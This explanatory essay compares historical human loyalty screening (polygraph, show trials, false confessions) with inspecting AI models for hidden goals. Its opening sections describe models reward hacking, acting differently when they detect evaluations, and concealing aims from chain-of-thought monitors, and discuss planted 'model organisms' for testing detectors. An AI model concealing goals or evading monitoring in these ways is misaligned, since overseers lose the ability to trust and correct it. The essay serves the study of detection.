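# Human loyalty screening as a precedent for inspecting AI models for hidden goals

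## What it takes to find a hidden goal

Governments, employers and courts have long tried to identify people who profess loyalty to them but secretly intend harm. Over the past century they have used lie detectors, forced confessions, loyalty boards and background investigations. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now similarly want to know whether a model that behaves well under inspection also behaves well elsewhere, and for the reasons it gives. In both cases, the inspector is looking for a hidden goal, which is an aim that a person or model acts on, or would act on given the chance, while concealing it from those in charge.

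Every human plotter assumes that he can think things without saying them. England's Treason Act of 1351 made it treason to "compass or imagine" the king's death, and a long line of judges and commentators held that the intention itself was the crime. The Act still required an open deed. Matthew Hale, a seventeenth-century jurist, explained that intention is an internal act, and that only God could judge it unless something outward showed it. Chief Justice Brian had remarked in 1477 that "the devil himself knoweth not the thought of man". Courts did not always require such a deed. Caribbean colonies copied the Act's wording into their slave codes, and in 1823 the authorities in Jamaica hanged eight enslaved people for, among other things, imagining the death of the white people of one parish. An editor who later published the case noted that nobody had alleged an overt act.

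An AI model does not have the same privacy as a person being screened for loyalty. Its developers can record every number it computes while producing an answer, ask it the same question a thousand times, and look up what they trained it on. But recording those numbers falls far short of understanding them, and researchers don't yet know how much the records reveal about a model's aims.

### A mind that is partly readable

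A language model is a computer program that continues a text one word, or piece of a word, at a time. It uses a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers arranged in layers. Developers set these numbers by training the network rather than by hand. They first have it predict the next word across an enormous body of text, adjusting the numbers after each error. In later rounds of training, they reward the kinds of answer they want.

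Activations are the numbers the network computes internally while it processes a text. They change with every word, while the network's adjustable numbers normally stay fixed once training ends. Activations are easy to save but hard to interpret, because no engineer assigned them a meaning. Researchers often rely on probes, which are small classifiers trained to read one property from the activations.

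Many current models also produce a chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before its answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from several leading AI laboratories and safety institutes, gives two reasons why this text might expose bad intent. The first is that in a transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models, information moves up through the layers as the model produces each word, and it can get from a late layer back to an early one only through the words already written. A long enough piece of step-by-step reasoning therefore has to pass through the text, which serves as working memory. The second is that developers of reasoning models mostly reward only the final answer, so the reasoning can contain things that training discourages in the answer. Models that exploited flaws in their training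 tasks have written phrases such as "Let's hack" beforehand. The paper also warns that a harmful act may need little reasoning, that the text can look innocent while the computation that matters happens in the activations, and that a change of training method could make the text unreadable.

A program can learn a bad goal that nobody gave it. The standard example is a video game described in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), in which a program learned to reach a coin that always lay at the end of the level. When the coin was somewhere else, the program still navigated competently, but to the wrong place. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) stresses that the reward was exactly right, since the program earned it if and only if it collected the coin. But getting the coin and getting to the end fitted the training equally well, and the program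 learned the goal its designers did not intend. In an experiment from *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a program had to visit coloured spheres in the correct order and learned to do so by following an expert. When it was paired with a partner that took the wrong order, it kept following even though it was losing points.

Language models can pick up unwanted tendencies in less obvious ways. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) examines how further training on one narrow task can make a model misbehave across a broad range of questions, though unevenly. A hidden goal requires more than such tendencies, because the model has to represent, in some form, what its overseers want and act to keep its own aim out of their sight. The coin-seeking program concealed nothing, and anyone who moved the coin could see the fault.

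### Four kinds of evidence

Treason law demanded evidence of conduct, meaning what the subject does. If a clerk is caught copying secret files for a foreign embassy, his disloyalty is clear. Good conduct is harder to interpret, because a patient plotter behaves just as his loyal colleagues do until his chance comes. An inspector can stage a chance, but the subject must not realise it is staged. That condition already looks doubtful for models. Some can tell an evaluation from real use and adjust their behaviour to match, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), a press release for an international assessment led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

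Testimony covers everything the subject says about itself, from an oath to a confession. It addresses intention more directly than any other evidence, but it is also the evidence the suspect controls most fully. A practised liar can give the same denial as an honest person, and enough pressure can make an innocent person confess. A model's denial comes from a system whose training rewarded agreeable answers. Its chain of thought is harder to classify. Korbak and colleagues argue that when a user simply asks an ordinary model to think aloud, the text is under the same pressure to look helpful and harmless as any other answer. That makes it testimony. Reasoning that developers have never directly rewarded or punished is closer to an internal signal.

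Investigators can also examine records of the past. For a person these include debts, travel and former associates; for a model, they include its training data, its rewards and the logs of its use. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company used such records to trace a harmless habit its models had developed of mentioning goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 percent. Usage logs showed that a "Nerdy" personality setting produced 2.5 percent of all responses but 66.7 percent of the mentions of "goblin". Investigators then compared outputs from training and found that the reward for a nerdy style had favoured creature words in 76.2 percent of the datasets they audited. The habit had also spread to responses without that setting. OpenAI could trace it because users and staff had noticed an odd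 word that the company could search for, but an inspector looking for an unknown goal has no such word. Records also can't establish present intention, because a man who resolved last week to betray his employer has the same file as he had the week before.

Internal signals, the fourth kind, include pulse, breathing and sweat in a person and activations in a model. They are closer to the thought itself than the other kinds, but somebody has to interpret them. A person's heart can race from fear of exposure or from fear of a false accusation. Activations hold far more detail, but those at any one layer do not capture all the reasoning behind an answer. Even if an inspector could prove that a statement was a deliberate lie, he would still have to find out its purpose, because people lie to hide embarrassments as well as conspiracies.

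### How to mark a test

Whatever evidence an inspector uses, someone has to check how often the method gets the answer right, and the vocabulary for this is easiest to learn from medicine. Take a blood test with invented but unremarkable figures. It flags 90 of every 100 people who have the disease; that share is its sensitivity, or recall. It also flags 5 of every 100 healthy people, which is its false positive rate. The base rate is the share of those tested who really have the disease. A patient with a positive result wants to know something else, the chance that a flagged case is a real one, and this is the positive predictive value. It depends heavily on who takes the test:

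| Who takes the same test | Real cases | Real cases flagged | Others flagged | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 patients with telling symptoms | 500 | 450 | 25 | 95% |
| 10,000 people with no symptoms | 100 | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 10,000 employees, if it could detect plotters | 10 | 9 | about 500 | 2% |

The test is the same in every row. The second and third rows are screening, where a whole population is tested without suspicion of any one member. The first row is more like a specific-incident test, in which an examiner questions a few suspects about a known event, such as a theft or a leak. If money has vanished from a safe and one of the four people with keys took it, the base rate is one in four, and the examiner has something definite to ask about. A search for disloyalty across a large workforce has neither a high base rate nor a specific event to ask about. The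 US National Research Council made the arithmetic of base rates central to its 2003 review of the polygraph.

Most tests give a score, and somebody chooses the cut-off above which it counts as a positive result. A lower cut-off catches more real cases but also flags more innocent people. The accuracy index, or AUROC, is the chance that a test scores a random real case above a random innocent one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. It doesn't depend on the cut-off, which makes it useful for comparing methods. But it leaves out the base rate, so nobody can tell from it alone how many innocent people a screening programme will accuse.

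Calculating any of these figures requires ground truth, meaning independent knowledge of who was lying. In medicine, a biopsy may provide the equivalent. Investigators looking for spies tend to get it late or never, and a spy who passes the test and goes unnoticed is counted as a correctly cleared employee. Psychologists get ground truth by telling volunteers to lie, which makes the tests somewhat less realistic.

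The AI counterpart is the model organism, a model that researchers train to have a known flaw, such as a hidden goal, so that they can try detection methods on it. Because they planted the flaw, they can tell whether a method has found it. It is less certain whether success on planted flaws predicts success on natural ones. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) tabulated eleven earlier projects. All had measured how reliably the planted behaviour appeared, but none had fully reported whether the model could still hold an ordinary conversation.

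That omission can distort results in both directions. Wang and colleagues re-examined 19 small models with harmless planted quirks, using the logit lens, a tool that translates activations partway through the network into the words they point towards. The tool recovered the quirk better in models that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76), so damaged models can make a detection method look worse than it is. Some training recipes instead left traces of the quirk in the activations even on unrelated text, which makes detection unrealistically easy. These are correlations in models far smaller than commercial ones, but a detection rate from a single model organism is still somewhat suspect until it has been repeated on organisms with a different training history.

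### People as lie detectors

Any screening instrument has to outperform a person judging without one. Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, pooled 206 studies in which 24,483 people tried to tell lies from truths without training or equipment. In a typical study, 41 judges each considered 16 short statements by strangers, usually half of them lies. On average the judges were right 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for coin-flipping. They recognised 47 percent of the lies and mistook 39 percent of the truths for lies. When half the statements were lies, a verdict of "lie" was correct about 56 percent of the time. If only one statement in a hundred were a lie and the error rates stayed the same, that figure would drop to little more than 1 percent.

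Bond and DePaulo argued that people do have some ability to detect lies, since the gap between how they rate truths and lies is larger than most effects in social psychology. But the ability is too weak to act on. In 19 studies that gave experts and laypeople the same statements, the experts (police officers, judges, customs officials and others) did no better. There is also no good evidence that a few people are exceptionally skilled at it. Science News' *Lie defectives* reported a follow-up analysis by the same two psychologists in which the best individual scores peaked at about 75 percent, no higher than the luckiest guessers would have reached.

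Judges seem to do poorly partly because they look for the wrong thing. Those who saw only video were right 50.5 percent of the time, while those who could hear the speaker did a few points better. Speakers with a strong motive to be believed also looked less honest on video, whether or not they were lying. Judges believed 47 percent of them, compared with 54 percent of speakers with nothing at stake. These figures come from different studies, so other differences may contribute, but the result is a problem for anyone who questions employees whose jobs are at stake. Bond and DePaulo suggest that people expect liars to be tormented by guilt, when most liars find their lies easy to excuse. They offer this as a way to interpret the data and do not claim to have tested it.

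The judges' habit of believing most of what they hear is defensible. *In their own words*, a paper on fraud victims, points out that most people tell the truth most of the time, so a presumption of honesty is usually correct. Screening requires officials to drop that presumption for everyone at once.

Accuracy has stayed within a few points of 50 percent even when psychologists have tested murderers' lies and lies to lovers, rather than the laboratory lies that critics of this research call trivial. Bond and DePaulo themselves raise a more serious limitation, which is that the judges had to decide on the spot and could not check anything. When researchers asked people how they had discovered a lie in their own lives, few mentioned the liar's manner. Most had found out days, weeks or months later, from physical evidence or someone else.

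## The polygraph from the 1920s to 1988

The inventors of the polygraph hoped to detect a lie as a person told it, from involuntary changes in the body.

William Marston, a psychologist with a Harvard law degree, tried to detect lies by measuring blood pressure. He wrapped an inflatable cuff around a subject's arm, took about five readings a minute during questioning and drew a curve through them. He called the method "practically infallible", according to Invention & Technology's *The Truth About The Lie Detector*. From 1921 John Larson, a police psychologist in Berkeley, California, developed a machine that continuously traced heart activity and breathing on paper. Leonarde Keeler, who had worked with Larson while in high school, built a portable version in 1926. In the 1930s he added a pen that recorded the skin's electrical resistance, which drops when a person sweats.

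Later machines kept this design. A tube around the chest stretches with every breath, the cuff measures the pulse and slower changes in blood pressure, and two electrodes pass a tiny current through the fingers. All of them register arousal, the body's reaction to emotions such as fear, anger or embarrassment. *Scientific Validity of Polygraph Testing* (1983), a review by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, points out that no known bodily response is unique to lying, so the examiner has to infer a lie by comparing the subject's reactions to different questions.

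### The Frye case

Marston soon tried to bring his test into court. In 1921 James Alphonso Frye confessed to shooting a Washington doctor, then withdrew the confession, saying he had made it for a share of the reward money. His alibi failed. *Frye's Backstory* (2014) recounts that his lawyers turned to Marston, who tested Frye in jail for free and concluded that the confession was entirely false. The trial judge refused to let the jury hear Marston's conclusion. Marston remembered the judge objecting that the test took place weeks before Frye testified; in another account, the judge said that lie detection was not yet "a matter of common knowledge". The jury convicted Frye of second-degree murder.

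The appeal court upheld the judge's refusal. Van Orsdel (1923), in *Frye v. United States*, described the test's underlying theory that lying, unlike telling the truth, takes effort, and that this effort raises blood pressure. An honest but nervous subject's blood pressure should therefore start high and fall, whereas a liar's should rise as the questions approach what he is hiding. Without deciding whether the theory was true, the court held that a scientific principle must have "gained general acceptance in the particular field in which it belongs", and that physiologists and psychologists had not yet accepted this one.

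They had reason to hesitate, because around the time of the trial Larson wrote to Marston about people who had lied without any appreciable change in blood pressure. Frye spent nearly 18 years in prison and never again took responsibility for the killing, but nobody has established whether Marston was right about him.

### Relevant and irrelevant questions

By the early 1980s an examination usually lasted one to three hours, but the subject spent little of that time answering questions on the machine. Each set of questions took a few minutes, partly because the inflated blood pressure cuff becomes uncomfortable after ten or twelve. The examiner waited 15 to 20 seconds after each question for the reaction to subside. He also repeated the set several times, since a single jump in the readings might come from surprise or a shifted arm.

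The relevant-irrelevant format, which the Office of Technology Assessment credits to Marston, mixes questions about the offence ("Did you steal that money?") with trivial ones ("Is today Tuesday?"). The examiner infers that someone who reacts more strongly to the questions about the offence is lying about it. Larson used the format to look for a shoplifter among 38 women in a university dormitory, and the woman he identified later confessed. But the inference is unreliable, because honest people can also tell which questions matter, and few would take an accusation of theft as calmly as a question about the day of the week.

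Private employers and the National Security Agency (NSA), a US intelligence agency, used versions of the format for screening because it needs no known crime. An examiner could ask about a dozen topics, such as drug use, theft and contact with foreign agents, and pursue any that drew an unusual reaction. The topics that drew little reaction helped supply the baseline. This works only if an applicant lies about a few matters at most. Someone whose whole story was false might react to nearly everything, so no single answer would stand out.

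### Comparison questions

In the 1950s a lawyer named John Reid tried to fix the test format by adding questions meant to worry innocent people. Examiners called these control questions, and later comparison questions.

Suppose $750 has gone missing from an office. Before the test, the examiner tells a suspect that he needs to find out whether the suspect is the type of person who would steal, and asks whether he ever took anything from an earlier workplace. If the suspect admits to taking some pencils, the examiner dismisses the admission and rewords the question to ask whether he has taken anything else. The examiner also keeps the suspect from admitting too much, because he wants the suspect to answer "no" while doubting that the answer is quite true. During the test, the examiner compares the suspect's reaction to this question with his reaction to "Did you take the $750?"

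A stronger reaction to the question about the $750 counts as a sign of lying, and a stronger reaction to the vague question about the past counts as a sign of honesty. Cleve Backster, who set up the Central Intelligence Agency's (CIA's) polygraph programme, devised a scoring system in which the examiner gives plus or minus points for each pair of questions and each bodily measure. The examiner judges the person truthful if the total is far enough above zero and deceptive if it is far enough below. Anything in between is inconclusive.

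The seemingly objective scoring rests on a doubtful assumption that an innocent suspect will worry more about a half-forgotten lapse than about the crime that could send him to prison. The examiner also has to mislead suspects about the purpose of the comparison questions, because a suspect who works it out can make himself react to them.

An innocent person can fail because the accusation frightens him. Floyd Fay, arrested for a murder in Ohio in 1978, agreed to take a polygraph test and to let prosecutors use the result in court. He failed, was convicted, and served three years before investigators found the real killers.

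The comparison is even harder to defend in screening. Reid's firm asked job applicants whether they had stolen merchandise from an employer in the past five years, and compared their reactions to that question and to "Did you ever steal anything in your life?" The Office of Technology Assessment saw no clear reason why an honest applicant should care more about one question than the other.

### Testing for knowledge instead of lies

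David Lykken, a psychologist who became a leading critic of the lie detector, proposed a different kind of test in 1959. He called it the guilty knowledge test, though it is now usually known as the concealed information test. In one of his lab studies, volunteers acted out a theft and hid what they had taken. The examiner then asked whether the thief had hidden it in the men's room, on the coat rack, in the office, on the windowsill or in the locker. A culprit should react most to the true hiding place because he recognises it, while an innocent person has no reason to react to it more than to the others.

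Here the examiner infers knowledge from a bodily reaction. The suspect's fear doesn't matter, since fear of the test should affect all five answers alike. The method requires that the five answers sound equally plausible to an outsider, that the culprit noticed and remembered the detail, and that nobody has told the innocent suspects about it.

If those conditions hold, anyone can calculate how often an innocent person will fail. He has a one in five chance of reacting most strongly to the true item on one question. His chance of doing so on all six of six independent questions is one fifth to the sixth power, or 1 in 15,625. An examiner would rarely demand a perfect score, because culprits forget things. The table shows the effect of different cut-offs, assuming for illustration that a culprit reacts most strongly to the true item 80 percent of the time.

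| True items needed to fail, out of six | Innocent people who fail | Culprits who fail |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | 9.9% | 98% |
| 4 or more | 1.7% | 90% |
| 5 or more | 0.16% | 66% |
| All 6 | 0.006% | 26% |

Leaked details make these odds much worse. If an innocent suspect has read three of the six details in a newspaper and reacts to each of them, he needs only one chance reaction among the other three to reach four. His chance of failing at that cut-off rises from 1.7 percent to 49 percent. The test is also useless when a suspect admits he was in the room but says someone else fired the shot.

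Examiners sometimes ran a similar test without knowing the answer. For example, they read an embezzler a series of amounts and took the one that produced the largest reaction as the sum he had stolen. This may give investigators a lead, but some amount will always produce the largest reaction, even in a person who stole nothing.

A search for disloyalty doesn't start from a known event, so examiners have no details that only a guilty person would recognise. The polygraph format with the soundest logic depends on such details, so it can't be used to search for hidden goals in general. Loyalty screeners had to ask about those goals directly.

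### Oak Ridge

The first large attempt to screen workers with the polygraph took place at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where the US government processed uranium for nuclear weapons. Security officers there worried that workers would steal the uranium. They considered searching people as they left, but decided against it because it would have required strip searches. They also wanted to know whether any employees had become disloyal since their background investigations.

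Linehan (1990), in *The Oak Ridge Polygraph Program*, describes what they did instead. On February 17, 1946, Keeler and an assistant, Russell Chatham, began testing 690 employees in the building that handled the final product. Of these, 129 (18.7 percent) made what Linehan calls adverse admissions:

| What employees said | Number |
|---|---|
| They had stolen tools or supplies | 75 |
| They had used an alias | 22 |
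| They had concealed spills of uranium product | 11 |
| They had stolen some of the product | 9 |
| They knew of others who had stolen it | 7 |
| They had revealed secret information to unauthorised people | 5 |

Some of the admitted conduct was serious, but admissions don't show how many thieves passed or how many honest workers produced suspicious charts. Linehan, a member of the American Polygraph Association writing in a polygraph journal, mentions no saboteur or foreign agent among the 690.

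The programme grew until Chatham's firm had eleven examiners testing up to 100 people a day. Workers who handled the final product took the test every three months, and others took it once or twice a year. Examiners asked about acts, such as removing uranium since the last examination. They also asked directly about hidden goals: "Do you intend to do damage to this project or the United States?" Chatham's director of research justified asking about intent by arguing that it is part of a person's character. He offered no way to tell a saboteur's reaction to that question from the reaction of a loyal worker who found it insulting.

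In 1951, an engineer from New York who wanted to visit Oak Ridge reacted to polygraph questions about sympathy with subversive movements. Asked to explain, he named friends from about 1939 who had been Communists. He reacted again in later tests and admitted that he was not using his legal name. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) then found that his first wife had registered to vote as a Communist. Officials barred him from Oak Ridge but let him keep his limited access to secrets in New York. The tests had led to facts about his past that he preferred to keep quiet, but none of them showed that he meant harm.

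The polygraph had its clearest effects on people who had not yet been tested. So many workers returned stolen tools before their tests that one supervisor complained his inventory no longer balanced. A secretary said that people called her office to confess to putting used carbon paper in the wrong wastebasket. Staff had the impression that careless talk about secrets had fallen by 50 to 70 percent, but the site had also increased its security training.

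Some officials valued the polygraph mainly for this effect. In June 1947 an operations chief at the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that had taken over the site, advised against using it merely to duplicate the FBI's loyalty inquiries. *Continued and Extended Use of the Polygraph* (Sapirie, 1947) recommended using it against theft as "an added threat of discovery", provided that a report from the plant confirmed its success. The Commission ended the programme in April 1953, saying that it added only marginally to security.

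Linehan thought this was a mistake, and cited a 1984 news report that 1,710 pounds of bomb-grade uranium had vanished from the plant over three decades. He gave no figure for losses while the tests were running, so we can't tell whether the tests reduced them.

### A feared machine and an accurate one

The Oak Ridge workers had to believe the polygraph worked before they would return their tools, and examiners worked hard to create that belief. In the interview before a test, which could last 20 to 90 minutes, they told the subject that any lie would be obvious. Keeler liked to follow this with a card trick. The subject picked a playing card and answered "no" to every question about it. Keeler then announced which answers were lies and named the card. He used a marked deck, but federal examiners later did the trick with unmarked cards.

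People could admit things in the interview before the machine was switched on, and again in the conversation afterwards. If a chart looked deceptive, the examiner usually asked the subject to explain it. An anxious person might then admit a minor offence to explain a reaction that had some other cause. Larson, who lost faith in his own invention, came to regard the lie detector as "nothing more than a psychological third degree", meaning a way of forcing confessions without violence.

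Psychologists have tested whether believing in a lie detector is enough to make people more truthful. In "bogus pipeline" experiments, they attach volunteers to a fake machine, persuade them that it can read their true feelings, and compare their answers with those of people questioned without it. Farnam Street's *The Lie Detector Paradox* quotes the writer Vaughan Bell's summary of such studies, that people are more truthful when attached to a completely bogus lie detector. The summary doesn't give the size of the effect, and frank answers from volunteers are quite different from a confession of treason. Still, a fake machine measures nothing, so its accuracy index is 0.5, the same as chance. If a fake can draw out the truth, an agency cannot use the admissions it collects as proof that its polygraph detects lies.

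Confessions can make an examiner overrate his own skill. He presses the people whose charts look deceptive, and each confession confirms that he read the chart correctly. When a liar's chart looks calm, the examiner lets him go and never learns of the mistake.

The most widely accepted theory in 1983 was that the polygraph detects a liar's fear of being caught. If so, people who do not believe in the machine may react less, making the test less accurate, and may also have less reason to confess. A trained foreign agent is more likely to doubt the machine than a worker who stole a wrench.

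### The 1983 review and the 1988 Act

By the early 1980s the US government was relying on the polygraph more than ever. Federal agencies conducted about 7,000 examinations in 1973 and reported 22,597 in 1982, including 9,672 by the NSA. The 1982 total excludes the CIA, which declined to give a figure. In March 1983 President Reagan authorised agencies to require tests of employees when investigating leaks, with penalties for refusing. The Department of Defense proposed to screen staff who had access to its most sensitive secrets. A House committee had already asked the Office of Technology Assessment whether scientific evidence supported these uses of the polygraph.

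The Office answered that it depended on the use. In investigations of specific crimes, comparison question tests beat chance but made substantial errors. In ten field studies, they correctly identified an average of 86 percent of the guilty and 76 percent of the innocent. The Office found only four relevant studies of screening, all seriously flawed, and none tested the uses the government was proposing. The CIA said that classified research supported its programme, but the Office did not review that research.

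The review also considered base rates, twenty years before the National Research Council did. In its *Conclusions*, the Office calculated that if one employee in 1,000 were leaking secrets, a polygraph that was right 95 percent of the time would flag about 50 innocent people for each leaker it caught. Even at 99 percent accuracy, this ratio, called the false positive index, would be 10. The FBI had reached a similar view about criminal cases, and its rules forbade "dragnet-type screening" of large numbers of suspects.

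The NSA told the Office of Technology Assessment that it had very few false positives in practice and never relied on the test alone. It added that its security officials cared most about the information people gave before and after the test. The Office inferred that the NSA, and possibly the CIA, used the polygraph less to detect lies than "as a technique of interrogation to encourage admissions". No study had examined how accurate the polygraph was when used that way.

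Private employers had been testing people on an even larger scale. One Dallas firm ran 42,000 tests on job applicants in 1964, and by the 1970s employers used the polygraph for screening more than the police used it to solve crimes. Massachusetts had banned compulsory employment tests in 1959, and a few other states followed. In 1988 Congress passed the Employee Polygraph Protection Act, which prohibited employers from requiring applicants or employees to take a lie-detector test, according to Invention & Technology. The Act exempted some industries, such as private security, and every government agency, so the NSA could still require its staff to take the test.

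## Show trials and forced confessions, 1936 to the 1950s

The Soviet secret police used exhaustion and threats to get confessions, whereas American polygraph examiners persuaded people that a machine could expose their lies. Very few of the Soviet prisoners held out, and from 1936 to 1938 the Soviet government put a few dozen of those who had confessed on public trial in Moscow.

### The Moscow trials

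Many of the defendants had been revolutionaries alongside Lenin. Several had opposed Joseph Stalin in the 1920s, then publicly admitted their errors and promised loyalty. Prosecutors claimed that these promises were false and that the defendants had secretly worked for years, on orders from the exiled revolutionary Leon Trotsky, to destroy the state they served.

| Trial | Defendants | Best known | Main charges | Shot |
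|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 1936 | 16 | Grigory Zinoviev, Lev Kamenev | Murdering the party leader Sergei Kirov and plotting to kill Stalin | 16 |
| January 1937 | 17 | Georgy Pyatakov, Karl Radek | Sabotaging industry and spying for Germany and Japan | 13 |
| March 1938 | 21 | Nikolai Bukharin, Alexei Rykov | Spying, murder and plotting to break up the Soviet Union | 18 |

The prosecution had little evidence apart from the defendants' own words. Interrogators worked in relays to keep prisoners awake for days, and they threatened prisoners' families. Before the trials, they rewrote the defendants' statements until the accounts matched. Alexander Orlov, a secret police officer who later defected, wrote that Zinoviev and Kamenev agreed to confess after Stalin promised to spare them and their relatives. Orlov had the story second-hand. The state shot both men within a day or so of the verdict,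 and later shot a son of each.

Even the official transcripts record some resistance from defendants. On the first day of the 1938 trial Nikolai Krestinsky, a former diplomat, pleaded not guilty and told the court that his earlier confession was false. He had signed it because he thought a denial made in prison would never reach the party's leaders. The next day he confessed again and blamed his denial on "false shame". Bukharin accepted responsibility for everything the alleged conspiracy had done, but denied spying or plotting to murder Lenin. In his last speech he called relying on the accused's confession "a medieval principle of jurisprudence".

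### The hotel in Copenhagen

Trotsky was living in Mexico by then, so he could answer the charges only outside the courtroom. In March 1937 an American committee for his defense set up a commission of inquiry, chaired by the philosopher John Dewey. Some people dismissed the commission as a front for Trotsky's followers, as Dewey had feared. But the confessions included places and dates outside the Soviet Union, which anyone could check.

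Eduard Holtzman, a defendant in the first trial, testified that he travelled to Copenhagen in November 1932, when Trotsky was there to give a lecture. Holtzman said he went straight from the station to the Hotel Bristol, where he met Trotsky's son, Lev Sedov, in the lounge. He said Sedov then took him to Trotsky, who told him that Stalin had to be killed. But the Hotel Bristol had closed in 1917, and an insurance company had taken over the building. A Danish newspaper pointed this out about a week after Holtzman's execution.

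Communist newspapers replied that there was a Café Bristol near another hotel by the station. Holtzman could have confused the names, so the missing hotel does not disprove his account by itself. The commission also checked college attendance records and witness accounts, which placed Sedov in Berlin while his father was in Denmark. His mother had telegraphed the French prime minister to ask for a visa so that the family could meet in France instead. Stamps in Sedov's passport showed that he entered France after his parents had left Copenhagen. The commission concluded that Sedov had not been in Copenhagen and that Holtzman had never seen Trotsky there.

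Pyatakov's confession had a similar flaw. He said he had flown from Berlin to Oslo in December 1935 to see Trotsky, but the airfield's director reported that no foreign aircraft had landed there that month.

Despite these errors, some of the defendants' contacts with Trotsky's circle were real. Sedov admitted that he had met Holtzman in Berlin, and the historian Pierre Broué later found letters showing that several groups opposed to Stalin had briefly joined forces in 1932. The interrogators invented a murder plot around these contacts. By the end of 1988 the Soviet authorities had cleared nearly all the defendants in the three trials.

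### Prague, 1952

After the Second World War, Soviet advisers helped allied governments stage their own show trials. In 1951 the Czechoslovak police arrested Rudolf Slánský, who had been general secretary of the Communist Party and one of the main organisers of its rule. A year later he and thirteen other officials confessed in court to treason and espionage on behalf of an alleged Zionist conspiracy. Eleven of the fourteen were of Jewish origin. The court sentenced three defendants to life in prison and the rest to death.

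Artur London, one of the three, later wrote that interrogators had kept him awake and on his feet, dictated his statements, and made him memorize his courtroom answers. In 1963 a Czechoslovak court annulled the verdicts. In 1968 the state named Josef Frank, one of the men it had hanged, a Hero of the Republic. These reversals are better ground truth than investigators of disloyalty usually get, because a communist government had good reason to keep defending the original verdicts.

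### What Hinkle and Wolff found

Confessions like these alarmed Western governments. They were particularly alarmed when Cardinal József Mindszenty, the head of the Catholic Church in Hungary, confessed publicly about six weeks after his arrest in December 1948. Many people suspected a secret technique of "brainwashing". Bryn Mawr College's *Intelligence & Warfare*, a web page on military psychology, recounts that the CIA commissioned a study from two doctors at Cornell to help protect its own agents and soldiers.

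Hinkle and Wolff's *Communist Interrogation and Indoctrination of "Enemies of the State"* (1956) concluded that the interrogators used refined versions of ordinary police methods, many of them older than the 1917 revolution, and had no secret technique. Hinkle and Wolff had examined people recently released from communist prisons, and relied on unnamed experts for their account of the police. The interrogators had no formal training in psychology or pharmacology, and most thought the polygraph a "useless gadget". Mindszenty's captors gave him stimulants to keep him awake and possibly sedatives to let him sleep, but no exotic drug.

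Important prisoners were usually first held alone in a cell where the light was always on. After four to six weeks, most were listless, confused and desperate to talk to anyone. If isolation was not enough, guards could also keep them hungry or cold, interrupt their sleep, or make them stand for a day or more, until their feet swelled to twice their normal size and they eventually hallucinated.

The interrogator almost never named the crime. He said he already knew what the prisoner had done and that the prisoner only had to admit it. Hinkle and Wolff thought this was often less cunning than it seemed, since the interrogator might have only a suspicion. He rejected the prisoner's first statement, whatever it contained, and demanded more details and more accomplices. When the prisoner was close to collapse, the interrogator would suddenly turn friendly, offer him tea and cigarettes, and suggest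 that they finish the paperwork. He alternated between pressure and kindness until he had a statement he could use. If a prisoner invented too much, the police cut the more fantastic parts.

Full cooperation did not protect a prisoner. The police assumed that nobody reveals everything voluntarily, so they put even prisoners who talked willingly through the same treatment once those prisoners had nothing more to say. An officer also could not easily conclude that he had the wrong man, because his superiors would censure him for arresting someone he later had to release.

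The public trials made these methods look more reliable than they were, because the police chose only prisoners they expected to repeat their confessions. The others were tried in secret or not at all. Even so, the Bulgarian communist leader Traicho Kostov twice repudiated his confession at his trial.

Hinkle and Wolff also argued that devotion to the party was decisive in the Moscow confessions of veteran revolutionaries, because interrogators persuaded the men that opposing Stalin was itself a crime and that the party needed them to sacrifice themselves. This part of their study is less convincing, since most of the men had been dead for nearly twenty years and could not be interviewed. In February 1956 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev gave a simpler explanation of the false confessions of the Stalin years, telling a closed session of a party congress that interrogators had obtained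 them through torture.

### Why innocent people confess

People also confess falsely to police who neither beat them nor hold them for weeks. *Police-Induced Confessions, 2.0* (Kassin, Cleary and colleagues, 2025) reports that false confessions contributed to nearly 30 percent of the US convictions that the Innocence Project, a legal charity, counts as overturned by DNA evidence. That figure includes cases in which a co-defendant's confession implicated the innocent person. In a broader registry of more than 3,600 exonerations, 13 percent of those wrongly convicted had themselves confessed. Both shares are higher in murder cases. These figures cover only known wrongful convictions, so they don't show what share of all confessions are false.

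Most people who falsely confess under questioning know that they are innocent. They want to sleep, go home or end the interview immediately, and a prison sentence seems distant and avoidable. Innocence can make confessing easier, because people expect the evidence to clear them later. Jeffrey Deskovic, who spent 16 years in prison for a rape and murder he did not commit, said he had told the police what they wanted to hear and thought it would be all right in the end.

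Other suspects begin to doubt their own memories. In 1973 Peter Reilly, aged 18, found his mother beaten to death. Police questioned him for hours and told him he had failed a polygraph test, which they said was infallible. He first said that the test was giving him doubts, then that it really looked as if he had done it, and finally described cutting her throat with a razor. The courts later cleared him. In a Nebraska case, two people still had vivid "memories" of taking part in a murder when DNA evidence cleared them twenty years later.

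Kassin and Kiechel (1996), in *The Social Psychology of False Confessions*, reproduced both effects in a laboratory. They asked 75 students to type letters that an accomplice read aloud, and warned them not to touch the ALT key because it would crash the computer. The computer crashed anyway, and the experimenter accused the student of pressing the key. All the students were innocent, and all denied it at first. In half the sessions, the accomplice claimed to have seen the student press the key. The accomplice read either slowly or so fast that the student could hardly be sure what he had typed.

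The false witness raised the share who signed a confession from 48 to 94 percent. With a slow pace and no witness, 35 percent signed, but none came to believe they were guilty. Everyone who faced both a fast pace and a witness signed. Of them, 65 percent later told someone outside the room that they had hit the key, and 35 percent made up details of how it happened.

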